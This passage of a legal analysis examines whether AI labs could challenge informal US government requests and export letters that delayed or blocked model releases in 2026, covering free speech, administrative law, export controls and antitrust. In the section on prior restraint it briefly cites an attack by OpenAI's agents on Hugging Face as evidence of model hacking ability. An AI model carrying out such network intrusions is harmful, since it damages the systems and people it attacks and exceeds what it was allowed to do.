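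An official who wants to avoid such a lawsuit can stay quiet or say that the government neither approved nor disapproved the decision, as the White House said of GPT-5.6.

The plaintiffs won, but Alonso's order did not require Apple or Facebook to restore what they had removed. In mid-November, more than a year after Apple removed Eyes Up, The Indianapolis Focal reported that the app was available on its own website and in Google's app store, but did not mention a return to Apple's.

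### When power changes hands

The January 2025 order came more than two years too late to stop the campaign that prompted it. It was consistent with the administration's later decision to settle the old lawsuits, but it was an instruction from the president to his own staff, and outsiders could not enforce it in court. It did not stop Bondi and Noem, nor did it stop the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission from pressing broadcasters over the comedian Jimmy Kimmel in September 2025.

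Officials also used the fight against censorship to justify new pressure. Law360's *DC Judge Stays State Dept. 'Censorship' Policy* reports that a judge in Washington, D.C., temporarily blocked a State Department policy in July 2026 that was supposed to combat censorship. The judge found that a coalition of researchers would probably prove that the policy unlawfully targeted people for their views and their work on content moderation.

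Platforms that had cooperated with one administration therefore faced another that called the cooperation censorship and wanted different material removed. AI labs could face a similar reversal. A future administration might accuse a lab of helping officials favor certain customers during a limited release, or press it to release models sooner. A lab that had delayed a model because of a phone call rather than a statute would have to explain why it agreed, without a legal requirement to cite in its defense.

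## Is releasing an AI model protected speech?

Nobody in *Murthy v. Missouri* disputed that Facebook posts are speech. An AI lab suing over a delayed release would first have to establish that releasing a model is speech. If a release is only a product launch, like that of a new aircraft, *Vullo*'s rule against government coercion to suppress speech does not apply, and the lab has to rely on other law.

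The Supreme Court has not decided whether software or the output of a language model is speech. After the Fable shutdown, Dean Ball, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, called First Amendment questions the most important legal questions in AI and asked who outside the labs could bring test cases. He also wanted lawyers to get past the slogan "code is speech".

Four parts of a release might count as speech:

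- source code, the instructions programmers write to train and run the model;
- weights, the numbers the model learns in training, which determine how it responds;
- outputs, the text and code the model produces for users;
- the developer's choices about what the model should say and refuse.

The slogan fits the 2026 requests badly because OpenAI and Anthropic keep the code and weights of their leading models on computers they control. Fable users send prompts and get replies but never see the code or weights, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. A lab challenging one of the requests would therefore base its argument mainly on its model's outputs and its own choices. Arguments about code and weights matter more for developers who let people download their models. But judges have been ruling on code for 25 years and are likely to start from those cases.

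### Source code

Two appeals courts extended the First Amendment to source code in disputes over encryption exports. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a professor wanted to publish an encryption program without an export license. The Ninth Circuit ruled for him because cryptographers use source code to state ideas precisely and check each other's work. It later withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never took place, so other courts do not have to follow it.

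The Sixth Circuit went further in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), holding that the First Amendment protects source code in general. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. Under its reasoning, courts consider what the code does only when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it.

On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit rejected that comparison in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. Defense Distributed shares files for 3D-printing guns, and New Jersey makes it a crime to send such files to residents without a manufacturer's license. The court reasoned that writing code, unlike writing a musical score, can itself make something happen. It held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code. Someone who claims protection must show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas, which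 depends on what kind of code it is, who sends it to whom, and why. Defense Distributed lost because its complaint did not explain what its files communicated or did, and it had turned down a chance to add details.

In August, Defense Distributed's lawyers asked the Supreme Court to take the case. Blackman and Flores (2026) argue in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that a court should consider what code does only after accepting that the First Amendment applies, as the Sixth Circuit had. New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, and the docket listed no decision on whether to hear the case (*Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport*, 2026). If the justices take it, their ruling could determine how much a developer must prove before a court asks why officials wanted a delay.

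### Model weights

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal guide for lawmakers considering limits on dangerous AI, concludes that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not weights. Engineers write algorithms in readable languages and discuss them with one another, but nobody discusses a model's weights number by number. The guide compares weights to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs and people do not normally read. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) also treats weights mainly as instructions to a machine.

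The comparison with object code is weaker than Mark and Scher suggest. According to the Third Circuit, the Ninth Circuit expressed no opinion in *Bernstein* on whether object code is protected, because it had no evidence of how people used object code to communicate. Mark and Scher write that the Ninth Circuit refused to protect it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a case about software that unlocks DVDs, the Second Circuit presumed that even object code is protected when one programmer shares it with another. It still upheld the ban on distributing the software, because the ban targeted what the software did.

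EFF, a digital rights group that fought the encryption controls, argues that the principle behind those cases should also limit export controls on AI models. Defense Distributed suggests another argument for protecting weights when it calls its gun files "mere information stores" that do nothing until someone supplies other software and equipment. The same is true of a file of weights. Under the Third Circuit's test, a researcher who downloads weights to study how a model works has a better claim than a company that downloads them to run a customer service bot, because the researcher may well learn something from them.

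### Outputs

The leading case on whether AI outputs are protected speech is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Sewell Setzer III killed himself at fourteen after months of intimate exchanges with a Character.AI chatbot, and his mother sued the developer. The company argued that its users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's output.

Judge Anne Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but she would not yet rule, so early in the lawsuit, that the chatbot's replies were speech. The company had compared its chatbot to video games and social media, which the First Amendment protects, but had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" are speech. Her decision left open whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's outputs. The case settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

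Her ruling on users' rights could help a lab. A customer waiting for a delayed model may lack standing to sue, but the lab could sue and rely on the customer's right to receive the model's outputs.

Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, argue that a model's outputs are not speech because the model has no intentions, and that users therefore cannot claim a right to receive them as speech. Dobson Santiago (2026), in *The Listener's First Amendment*, answers that a listener's right does not depend on the speaker having one. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask for foreign communist propaganda before the post office would deliver it. The senders were foreign governments with doubtful First Amendment claims. Barthold similarly argues in TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment*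 that outputs are information the public has a right to receive.

The listener's argument is more persuasive because it does not require a judge to decide what goes on inside a machine. But *Lamont* involved text written by people, and applying it to text without a human author would be new. A narrower position in *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) would protect AI-generated content only so far as it bears on democratic self-government. That would cover a chatbot's essay about an election more easily than a program for breaking into a server.

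Judges may also hesitate to protect chatbot outputs from government interference because the same protection could shield developers from lawsuits by injured users. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* predicts that full protection would probably defeat most negligence claims over what chatbots say. Dobson Santiago would avoid this by letting people sue over a chatbot's design, such as missing age checks, while protecting the ideas the chatbot conveys. He concedes that design and ideas are hard to separate when the design feature at issue is a tendency to write manipulative messages.

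### The developer's choices

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a company engages in expression when it selects other people's posts and compiles them into its own product. A lab also chooses which requests its model should refuse and how the model should handle political questions. An article in Lawfare concludes from *Moody* that laws aimed at large language models regulate "pure speech" and should face strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a law to pass.

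In her separate opinion in the case, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a platform's owners make an expressive choice if they tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and let it decide what is hateful. Judge Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like this situation. The distinction between people's decisions and an AI tool's should help labs with some of their choices and not others. People at a lab decide that a model must refuse to help with a certain kind of attack, but they don't choose the words of an individual reply.

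A demand to change a model interferes more directly with the developer's choices about what the model expresses than a request to delay its release does. *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (Özden, 2026) draws on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), where the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not force a designer to make custom wedding websites expressing a message she rejected. Anthropic might have argued that the Pentagon was likewise forcing it to build a model that expressed values it did not hold. Because *303 Creative* concerned custom work, the argument would be stronger for a model built specially for the military than for one Anthropic sells to everyone.

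Anthropic won its First Amendment claim in California without having to prove that Claude is speech. Judge Lin ruled that officials had punished the company for its public statements. The law firm Jones Walker calls her decision the clearest limit yet on government reprisals against suppliers who speak out about the use of their technology. A lab that officials punish for criticizing them publicly could therefore sue even if courts treat its models as ordinary products.

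Fable 5 came back in July with new filters, though a delay usually leaves a model unchanged. speechmap's *Algorithmic Prior Restraint* objects that the Commerce Department had reviewed the thresholds at which the filters block a request, without a published standard or any means of appeal. The filters limited what the model would write, so a challenge to them would raise a clearer speech question than a challenge to the delay. But the filters were built to stop a technique that could help hackers find flaws in software, and nothing suggests that officials wanted to suppress an opinion.

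### Prior restraint

If a release is speech, a forced delay looks like a prior restraint. In the best-known prior restraint case, *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the government asked the courts to stop the newspaper from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court refused. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. By then, temporary court orders had delayed the newspaper's series for about two weeks, slightly longer than GPT-5.6 stayed on limited release.

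In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), the government persuaded a federal judge in Wisconsin to block a magazine from publishing an article that explained how a hydrogen bomb works. He thought the First Amendment could not protect information destructive enough to threaten life. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter with much of the same material, so no higher court ruled on the order.

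Mark and Scher doubt that a speculative danger from AI would meet this standard, since the judge in the *Progressive* case knew what a hydrogen bomb could do. They wrote in 2025, and officials now have better evidence, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. But evidence that some models can break into computer networks does not prove that releasing a particular model will cause immediate and irreparable harm. Labs could also reply, as the end of the *Progressive* case suggests, that a restraint achieves little if the same information is available elsewhere. Anthropic said that weaker public models could find the flaws that had alarmed officials about Fable.

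Under a licensing system, by contrast, a company must get approval before it speaks, even though no judge has banned anything. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a state board that had to approve every film before a cinema could show it. The Supreme Court allowed advance review but required the censor to approve the film or go to court within a short, fixed time. In court, the censor must prove that the film is unprotected, and the court must rule promptly. Later cases also required clear standards. Mark and Scher think a law requiring approval for frontier models could meet these conditions.

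The informal arrangements of 2026 did not.

| Safeguard | Request to limit GPT-5.6 | Voluntary review under the order of 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Clear standard | None published | Classified threshold |
| Short, fixed deadline | None announced; lasted about twelve days | Up to 30 days of government access |
| Prompt court review | No written order to challenge | None provided; the order creates no enforceable rights |
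| Government must justify the restriction | No; OpenAI sent experts to answer the testers' questions | No |

*Freedman* would apply only if the arrangement restrained speech and the lab had no real choice about joining it. *Bantam Books* shows that notices can amount to a prior restraint even when the sender cannot punish anyone.

The government could also argue that it was only regulating timing. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a permit system for large events in parks did not need all the *Freedman* safeguards, because it applied regardless of what speakers planned to say. The Court still required standards clear enough to guide officials and let courts review their decisions. Approving OpenAI's customers one by one, as Altman described it to his staff, would be hard to defend even under this less strict rule. Without a written standard, officials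 could favor a company they liked, and a judge would have nothing to check their decision against.

### Is a cyber delay aimed at expression?

Suppose a user asks a model to explain a common browser flaw, then to write code that exploits it, and then to run the code against a company's network. The explanation resembles a page from a textbook. Running the code is an act, and nobody has a free-speech right to break into a network. The exploit code falls in between, because it could teach a security engineer how the attack works but could also carry out the attack. The Third Circuit remarked that laws against distributing ransomware do not automatically violate programmers' right to free expression.

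Officials who delay a model because of its hacking ability are mostly worried about what people will do with it. Courts that treat code as speech have usually judged such restrictions under intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important government interest and a rule reasonably suited to it. The ban in *Corley* survived that test, and Mark and Scher expect many AI safety rules would too.

They also concede that a court might call a restriction based on a safety test content-based and apply strict scrutiny, because a language model acts largely by producing text and the test has to examine what the text says. Even then the government could win. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let Congress forbid an aid group from teaching peaceful dispute resolution to two designated terrorist organizations. The teaching was speech, but the Court accepted that it could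 help the organizations and did not require proof that an attack was imminent.

A delay is easier to challenge for its breadth than for its purpose. Holding back GPT-5.6 kept most customers from using it to write contracts or translate letters, not only to look for flaws in software. A filter on hacking requests would restrict less, but it would be a weaker alternative if users could easily get around it. The government could reply that the delay was short and that people could still use older models. A brief delay backed by specific evidence of a cyber threat would probably survive even if a court treated the release as speech. A delay would be harder to justify if it had no end date or if officials explained it by saying that the developers were American companies.

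### Requests about what a model says

In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because their chatbots had allegedly ranked Trump worst of the last five presidents on antisemitism. Bailey suggested the answers might break consumer protection law and demanded internal documents on how the companies suppressed or curated material. He had earlier helped lead Missouri's lawsuit over federal pressure on social media, as Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* notes.

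Lakier told Platformer that Bailey could enforce consumer protection law but could not threaten an investigation to change how a company's products describe the president. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, called the fraud theory "performatively ridiculous". A ranking of presidents is a political opinion, the kind of speech the First Amendment protects most strongly, and Bailey objected to the opinion itself. A security official's concern about hacking, by contrast, would not depend on where a model ranked Trump.

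The letters' legal basis is weak even if courts decide that outputs are not speech. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a state law restricting the sale of doctors' prescribing records. According to the Third Circuit, the justices assumed the records were a mere commodity but objected to the state's aim of suppressing marketing messages it disliked. A court could similarly treat a chatbot's ranking as a product and still bar a state from punishing the viewpoint. The comparison is imperfect because people, not machines, delivered the marketing in *Sorrell*. Branum, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, warns in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* that without protection for outputs, a government could dictate what chatbots say about gender or marriage.

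A March 2026 ruling in California also distinguishes between requiring developers to disclose facts about a model and controlling its answers. Elon Musk's xAI had challenged a state law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, Judge Jesus Bernal declined to block the law and treated the summaries as commercial speech, which gets less protection than political speech. xAI claimed that the state's real aim was to root out bias. Bernal disagreed, partly because nothing in the law was meant to steer what models say. The case is now before the Ninth Circuit.

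Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, is an attempt to influence model output. It requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma they should not promote. The order is easier to defend than Bailey's letters because it covers federal purchases, and a government can decide what it wants from its own software. It also states that the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market.

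That defense is weaker if the order affects the chatbots a company offers to the public. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government could not require aid groups to adopt its position on prostitution as a condition of funding, because the condition governed what they said outside the funded program. A lab can give federal agencies a separate version of its model with separate instructions. If an official threatened to cancel the contract unless the lab also changed the public version's political answers, the lab would have a much stronger First Amendment claim than OpenAI had over the delay of GPT-5.6.

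## Does administrative law reach an informal request?

A lab with a doubtful free-speech claim could argue instead that officials had no legal power to hold its model back. Under administrative law, courts can set aside federal agency decisions that exceed the agency's powers or lack a reasonable explanation. But when two White House offices ask a company to limit a launch, a judge may conclude that they made no decision the court can review.

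### Asking and commanding

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running, a few hours before a steelworkers' strike was due to begin. The companies obeyed under protest, sued, and won 6–3 in the U.S. Supreme Court less than two months after the seizure, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that a president's power to issue such an order "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself", and the Court found that Truman's order had neither basis. One statute did contain a seizure procedure, but government lawyers called it "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis.

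Judges often rely on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which Open Casebook's *Youngstown v. Sawyer (1952)* summarizes. Under its framework, a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action and weakest when Congress has ruled it out. If Congress has done neither, the president acts in a "zone of twilight" where the extent of that power is uncertain.

A president can ask for something without statutory authority because a request doesn't change anyone's legal rights or duties. If Truman had telephoned the steel companies and asked them to settle with the union, they could have refused, and a court would have had no order to strike down. In 1962, Kennedy publicly pressed the same industry to lower its prices without needing a statute. Congress can forbid particular requests, and it has made it a crime for a president to ask the tax authorities to audit a particular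 person, but no similar law covers requests about AI releases.

If the GPT-5.6 request was a command, officials needed a legal basis for it, and one is hard to find. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) looked for a statute that would let a president make labs submit models for vetting. They quickly dismissed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act of 1934. The Defense Production Act of 1950 was more promising, because it lets the government prioritize defense contracts and collect information from industry. President Biden used it in a 2023 order requiring AI testing, which Trump later rescinded. But Ball and Frazier found no clear basis in the act for making a lab hand over a model.

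Mark and Scher also think agencies would need new legislation before they could approve or reject releases. They cite the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance. They add that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI, an argument similar to the one Truman's lawyers made about steel.

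A compulsory delay of GPT-5.6 would therefore probably have been unlawful without new legislation. To get a court to rule that it was, a lab would most likely sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), a 1946 law with several requirements of its own.

### Is a White House office an agency?

The APA applies to agencies, which it defines as the authorities of the US government, with exceptions such as Congress and the courts. The list of exceptions does not include the president, but the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the act does not cover the president.

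The case began when Massachusetts lost a seat in the House of Representatives after the 1990 census, partly because of how the Commerce Department had counted military personnel overseas. The Commerce Secretary reports the census results to the president, who certifies each state's number of seats to Congress. Two years after deciding the case, the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Dalton v. Specter* that the secretary's report was not a final action and the president was not an agency. Massachusetts therefore could not use the APA against either of them.

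The legal scholar Kathryn Kovacs argues in *Constraining the Statutory President* that *Franklin* conflicts with the plain language of the Administrative Procedure Act. She objects that the decision lets presidents use powers delegated by Congress without the public involvement and court review that agencies face. Her textual argument is strong, but *Franklin* still binds the lower courts.

To decide whether a White House office is an agency, judges look for substantial independent authority, which an office that only advises the president lacks. In *Soucie v. David* (1971), the D.C. Circuit held that the Office of Science and Technology, the predecessor of OSTP, was an agency because it evaluated federal research programs as well as advising the president. In *Armstrong v. Executive Office of the President* (1996), the same court held that the National Security Council was not an agency.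 Both cases concerned access to government records, so they are an imperfect guide to a lawsuit over a delayed model.

OpenAI could cite *Soucie* against OSTP. ONCD's status is less settled. Congress created the office in 2021 mainly to advise the president on cyber policy, but also gave its director duties such as reviewing other agencies' cybersecurity budgets. Government lawyers could reply that neither office has authority over AI releases, and that officials at both were only passing on the president's wishes.

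The Commerce Department is an agency, and it was closely involved through CAISI's testing and the conversation between Lutnick and Altman that Axios reported. A lawyer for OpenAI would probably sue Lutnick and describe the delay as the department's decision. The government would answer that Commerce only tested the model, the White House only asked, and OpenAI decided. Under *Franklin*, dividing a decision between a department and the White House can put both parts beyond the APA.

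A lab could still sue the officials who carried out a president's wishes and argue that they had violated the Constitution. The steel companies sued Sawyer on this ground, but he had given them a written order.

### Was the request final?

A lawsuit under the APA usually needs a final agency action, meaning a completed agency decision with legal consequences. The standard test comes from *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), in which ranchers and irrigation districts in Oregon challenged a federal wildlife agency's opinion about endangered fish. The opinion called for minimum water levels in two reservoirs that another federal agency operated. The Supreme Court requires two things:

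- the agency has finished making its decision;
- the decision determines rights or obligations, or has legal consequences.

The wildlife opinion met both requirements. It was advisory in form, but the agency running the reservoirs would have risked legal penalties by ignoring it.

The GPT-5.6 request looks unfinished by this standard, because officials wanted time to test the model and OpenAI called the limited launch a short-term step. OpenAI could reply that the decision to keep most customers out during those days was complete, since the lost time could not be recovered. A court would probably side with the government, because agencies often pause activities while they investigate.

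Legal consequences would be harder still to prove, because refusing the request would have broken no law. When reporters wrote in July that the administration had cleared the model, a White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The official added that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". Government lawyers could cite that statement in a motion to dismiss.

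OpenAI's best response would be that the request was binding in practice. In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), the D.C. Circuit set aside a guidance document on air pollution monitoring that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had issued without following the procedure for a binding rule. The document ended with a disclaimer that it created no rights or duties, but the judges gave the disclaimer little weight because EPA staff and state officials were treating the document as mandatory.

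By that reasoning, the no-licensing clause in the 2 June order would not protect officials who ran a licensing system anyway. Altman's memo about customer-by-customer approval, which Quartz (2026) also reported, is the best evidence that they did. Emails in which officials rejected a named customer would be stronger evidence.

The same court reached the opposite result in *Center for Auto Safety v. NHTSA* (2006). Federal safety regulators had written to carmakers about when a company could limit a recall to certain regions, such as states where road salt makes cars rust. The carmakers followed the letters, but the court held that this voluntary compliance did not give the letters legal consequences, even if the letters changed what the companies did.

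The GPT-5.6 case is closer to the carmakers'. No official was applying a written standard to OpenAI, and launching early could not have violated a permit or rule.

Testimony in Congress has since given labs a somewhat better argument about later models. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for Commerce. In July a member of Congress asked him whether the government could compel the next lab to come forward voluntarily. According to Balcerek, he replied that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model if its developer skips the process in the June order. A lab could cite this as evidence that skipping the voluntary framework has consequences. But courts usually wait to review such a power until an agency uses it, and Kessler did not say that BIS would issue an export order against every lab that declined.

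A promise of protection might help a lab's legal case more than a warning would. In *Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes* (2016), the Supreme Court held that the Corps' finding about whether land contained federally protected waters was final. An unfavorable finding denied the landowner the five years of protection from certain government lawsuits that a favorable one would have given. If the framework assures labs that completing a review will protect them from export controls, the government's refusal to complete one might also count as final. The framework is unpublished, so outsiders cannot check whether it gives that assurance.

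### Who is injured?

OpenAI could show a financial injury, because for about twelve days it sold its best model to only a few customers. But Fortune noted that the company described its situation as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. Government lawyers would say OpenAI had chosen the loss, and OpenAI would have to explain why its public account was so much milder than Altman's memo.

A customer that officials had kept off the list could also have a claim. In *Bennett*, the ranchers could sue the wildlife agency even though another agency controlled the water, because the wildlife agency's opinion had a "determinative or coercive effect upon the action of someone else". A software company that lost business to one of the approved partners would have a more concrete injury than an ordinary user waiting for the model. It would still have to prove that officials rather than OpenAI had kept it off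 the list.

The short delay would be a problem for both OpenAI and a customer, because a lawsuit normally ends when the restriction does. Courts make an exception for brief disputes that the same plaintiff is likely to face again. OpenAI might qualify, because the anonymous source who spoke to Axios described the request as normal for models of that capability. A customer would find it harder to show that officials were likely to exclude it again.

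### The export letter

When Anthropic would not take Fable 5 down in June, Commerce replaced its request with an "is informed" letter. Such letters usually require a license for dealings with particular parties that may be involved in weapons programs, according to Just Security, and they often come before a broader public rule. The letter to Anthropic, however, covered every foreign national.

Law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

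Neither fits the letter well. The military intelligence rule concerns specified countries, so it is an odd basis for denying the model to a nurse in Canada. Mayer Brown accepts that the model's reported hacking ability gives some factual support to the worry about foreign intelligence services, but calls a worldwide requirement on that basis unprecedented.

The emerging technology provision, section 4817, raised a procedural problem. In Members of Congress' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter sent to Lutnick on 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that they said section 4817 requires. Kessler testified a month later that Commerce's "is informed" letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. He said that such letters do not require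 the formal agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review license applications. His answer fits letters under the military intelligence rule better than interim controls under section 4817.

Frazier (2026), in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, criticized the order on broader grounds: the public learned of it from Anthropic, no lab could have planned for it, and Commerce had not explained why its authority extended to an AI model. Frazier also thought that if models with advanced hacking ability were the problem, the government should have sent similar letters to other labs.

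### Is using a model remotely an export?

Fable runs on computers that Anthropic controls, so a user in Paris receives only text. Export law covers this exchange only if the reply or the user's access counts as an export of controlled technology.

BIS had long said that remote use of software was not an export as long as no technology or source code was transferred. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which companies rely on and were still on the bureau's website in June. Rozenshtein notes that the House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January to extend export controls to remote access. Congress would hardly need the bill if Commerce already had that power, though lawmakers sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt.

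The "deemed export" rule lets Commerce restrict what a lab shares with foreigners inside the United States, but it applies only to a release of technology or source code. A piece in the Harvard Law Review expresses doubt that answering a prompt is a release. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in 2016 that merely being able to access technology is not a release, because that does not reveal the technology.

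One of Commerce's two plausible replies is that access might slowly leak the technology, because foreign developers can send a model huge numbers of questions and train their own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. But ordinary software carries a similar risk, since a skilled engineer can work backward from a finished program to its source code, and the export rules still do not treat giving the program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

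Rozenshtein suggests a different theory, that a model's instructions for building a cyberweapon might count as "technology", which the regulations define as information necessary to develop or use other controlled items. That theory would be a better basis for controlling some replies than for banning all access. The June letter restricted both models entirely and did not name any controlled items that their replies would help someone build.

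Commerce's case is strongest for the weights, because anyone who has them can run the model. A control on the weights would affect Anthropic's foreign researchers but not ordinary customers, who never receive them. The better reading of the existing rules is that ordinary remote use is not an export.

Commerce lifted the license requirement without conceding the point. Lutnick wrote in a letter of 30 June that Anthropic no longer needed a license for any export or "deemed export" of the models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Commerce could still use the same theory to require a license for the next model.

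### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, took the dispute to court before Anthropic did. The American company, which has employees in Canada, used Fable 5 to build and run its legal software. On 23 June it sued the government in federal court in Washington. Its complaint alleged that the shutdown had done "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business (quoted in The Next Web, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026). Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and signaled that it would seek an injunction.

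MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable. That made its injury easier to prove than the injury of someone waiting for GPT-5.6 without a contract for it. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the export statute. It also claimed that Fable and its replies were "informational materials", which a separate economic sanctions law protects.

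No judge ruled on these arguments. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The restriction lasted 18 days, and the lawsuit was pending for only the last week.

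### What review is left?

Legion would have faced another obstacle if it had continued. Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts decisions under the export control act from most of the APA, including the sections on public comment and judicial review, with exceptions mainly for penalties. Commerce therefore does not have to defend an "is informed" letter as reasonable under the usual test.

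The previous export law contained the same exclusion, as the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review* shows. But in that law Congress also said it wanted the government to seek public comment on new export regulations where practicable.

A company can still challenge an export letter in three ways. First, it can claim a constitutional violation, such as retaliation for its speech. Second, it can disobey and defend itself if the government seeks a penalty. Few would choose that, since Lutnick's letter threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Third, it can argue that Commerce went so far beyond its powers that a court must step in even without the APA.

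That last argument rarely works. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese company challenged its place on the Commerce Department's export blacklist. The D.C. Circuit required the company to show that the department had violated a clear and mandatory statutory limit, which it failed to do. In 2025 the Supreme Court compared such claims to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football.

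Anthropic or Legion could thus have had the better reading of "export" and still lost. Judges ordinarily decide for themselves what an unclear statute means, under the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). But that decision relied on section 706 of the APA, one of the sections the export law excludes. Commerce's theory about remote access is doubtful, but no statute clearly forbids it.

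Commerce could have acted more openly. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS publish a temporary export category describing the capabilities that concern it, so that every developer would know the threshold. Lawsuits over such a rule would still face the same exclusion from the APA.

### Antitrust risk when rivals wait together

Labs that delay models at an official's request also take on a legal risk. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hold back new models for a month, customers could claim they had limited competition, and the official's approval might not protect the labs.

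*United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) concerned oil companies that had bought surplus gasoline in the mid-1930s to keep prices from falling. The companies said federal officials had known about the buying programs and supported their aims. A recovery law of the time offered antitrust immunity for plans the government had formally approved, but the companies had not obtained that approval. The Supreme Court upheld their convictions. It wrote that the buying programs would have had no immunity even if government employees had "winked at them or tacitly approved them", because Congress had specified how to obtain immunity.

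A lab that waits because the White House asked has not made an agreement with its rivals, and two labs that separately accept similar requests probably haven't either. The risk of such an agreement grows if an official passes messages between them, such as an assurance that one company will wait if the other does, or if labs use a shared meeting on the voluntary framework to agree on release dates. The jailbreak severity scale that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft and Google is much safer, as long as each company decides for itself what to release.

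A safety motive may not protect labs from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would endanger public safety. A court might be more lenient toward a short delay to fix a dangerous flaw, but labs cannot rely on that.

The Justice Department is unlikely to prosecute companies for doing what the White House wanted. Customers and state attorneys general can sue anyway, and successful plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. They generally have four years to bring a case, so a lab could face claims over a 2026 agreement after a new president takes office.

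The Defense Production Act offers a safer route because, as Ball and Frazier note, it allows voluntary arrangements between companies that might otherwise break antitrust law. The government has to sponsor the agreement, and the attorney general must find in writing that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve its purpose. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure in 2020 so that rival companies could coordinate supplies during the pandemic. No such agreement for AI releases is publicly known. Making one would require officials to put their terms in writing, which they have avoided doing in public.

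### Less formal, harder to review

Officials generally face less judicial review when they act less formally. Export letters are a partial exception, because Congress has exempted even these formal orders from the APA.

| Government act | Is there a clear decision to challenge? | Lab's main arguments | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private request, as with GPT-5.6 | No; the White House says the company decides | Hidden command without a statute, or coercion of speech | No final agency action |
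| Voluntary framework | Uncertain, since the text is secret | Binding in practice | Labs can formally decline |
| "Is informed" letter, as with Fable 5 | Yes | Violation of the Constitution or a clear legal limit | Exclusion from the APA |
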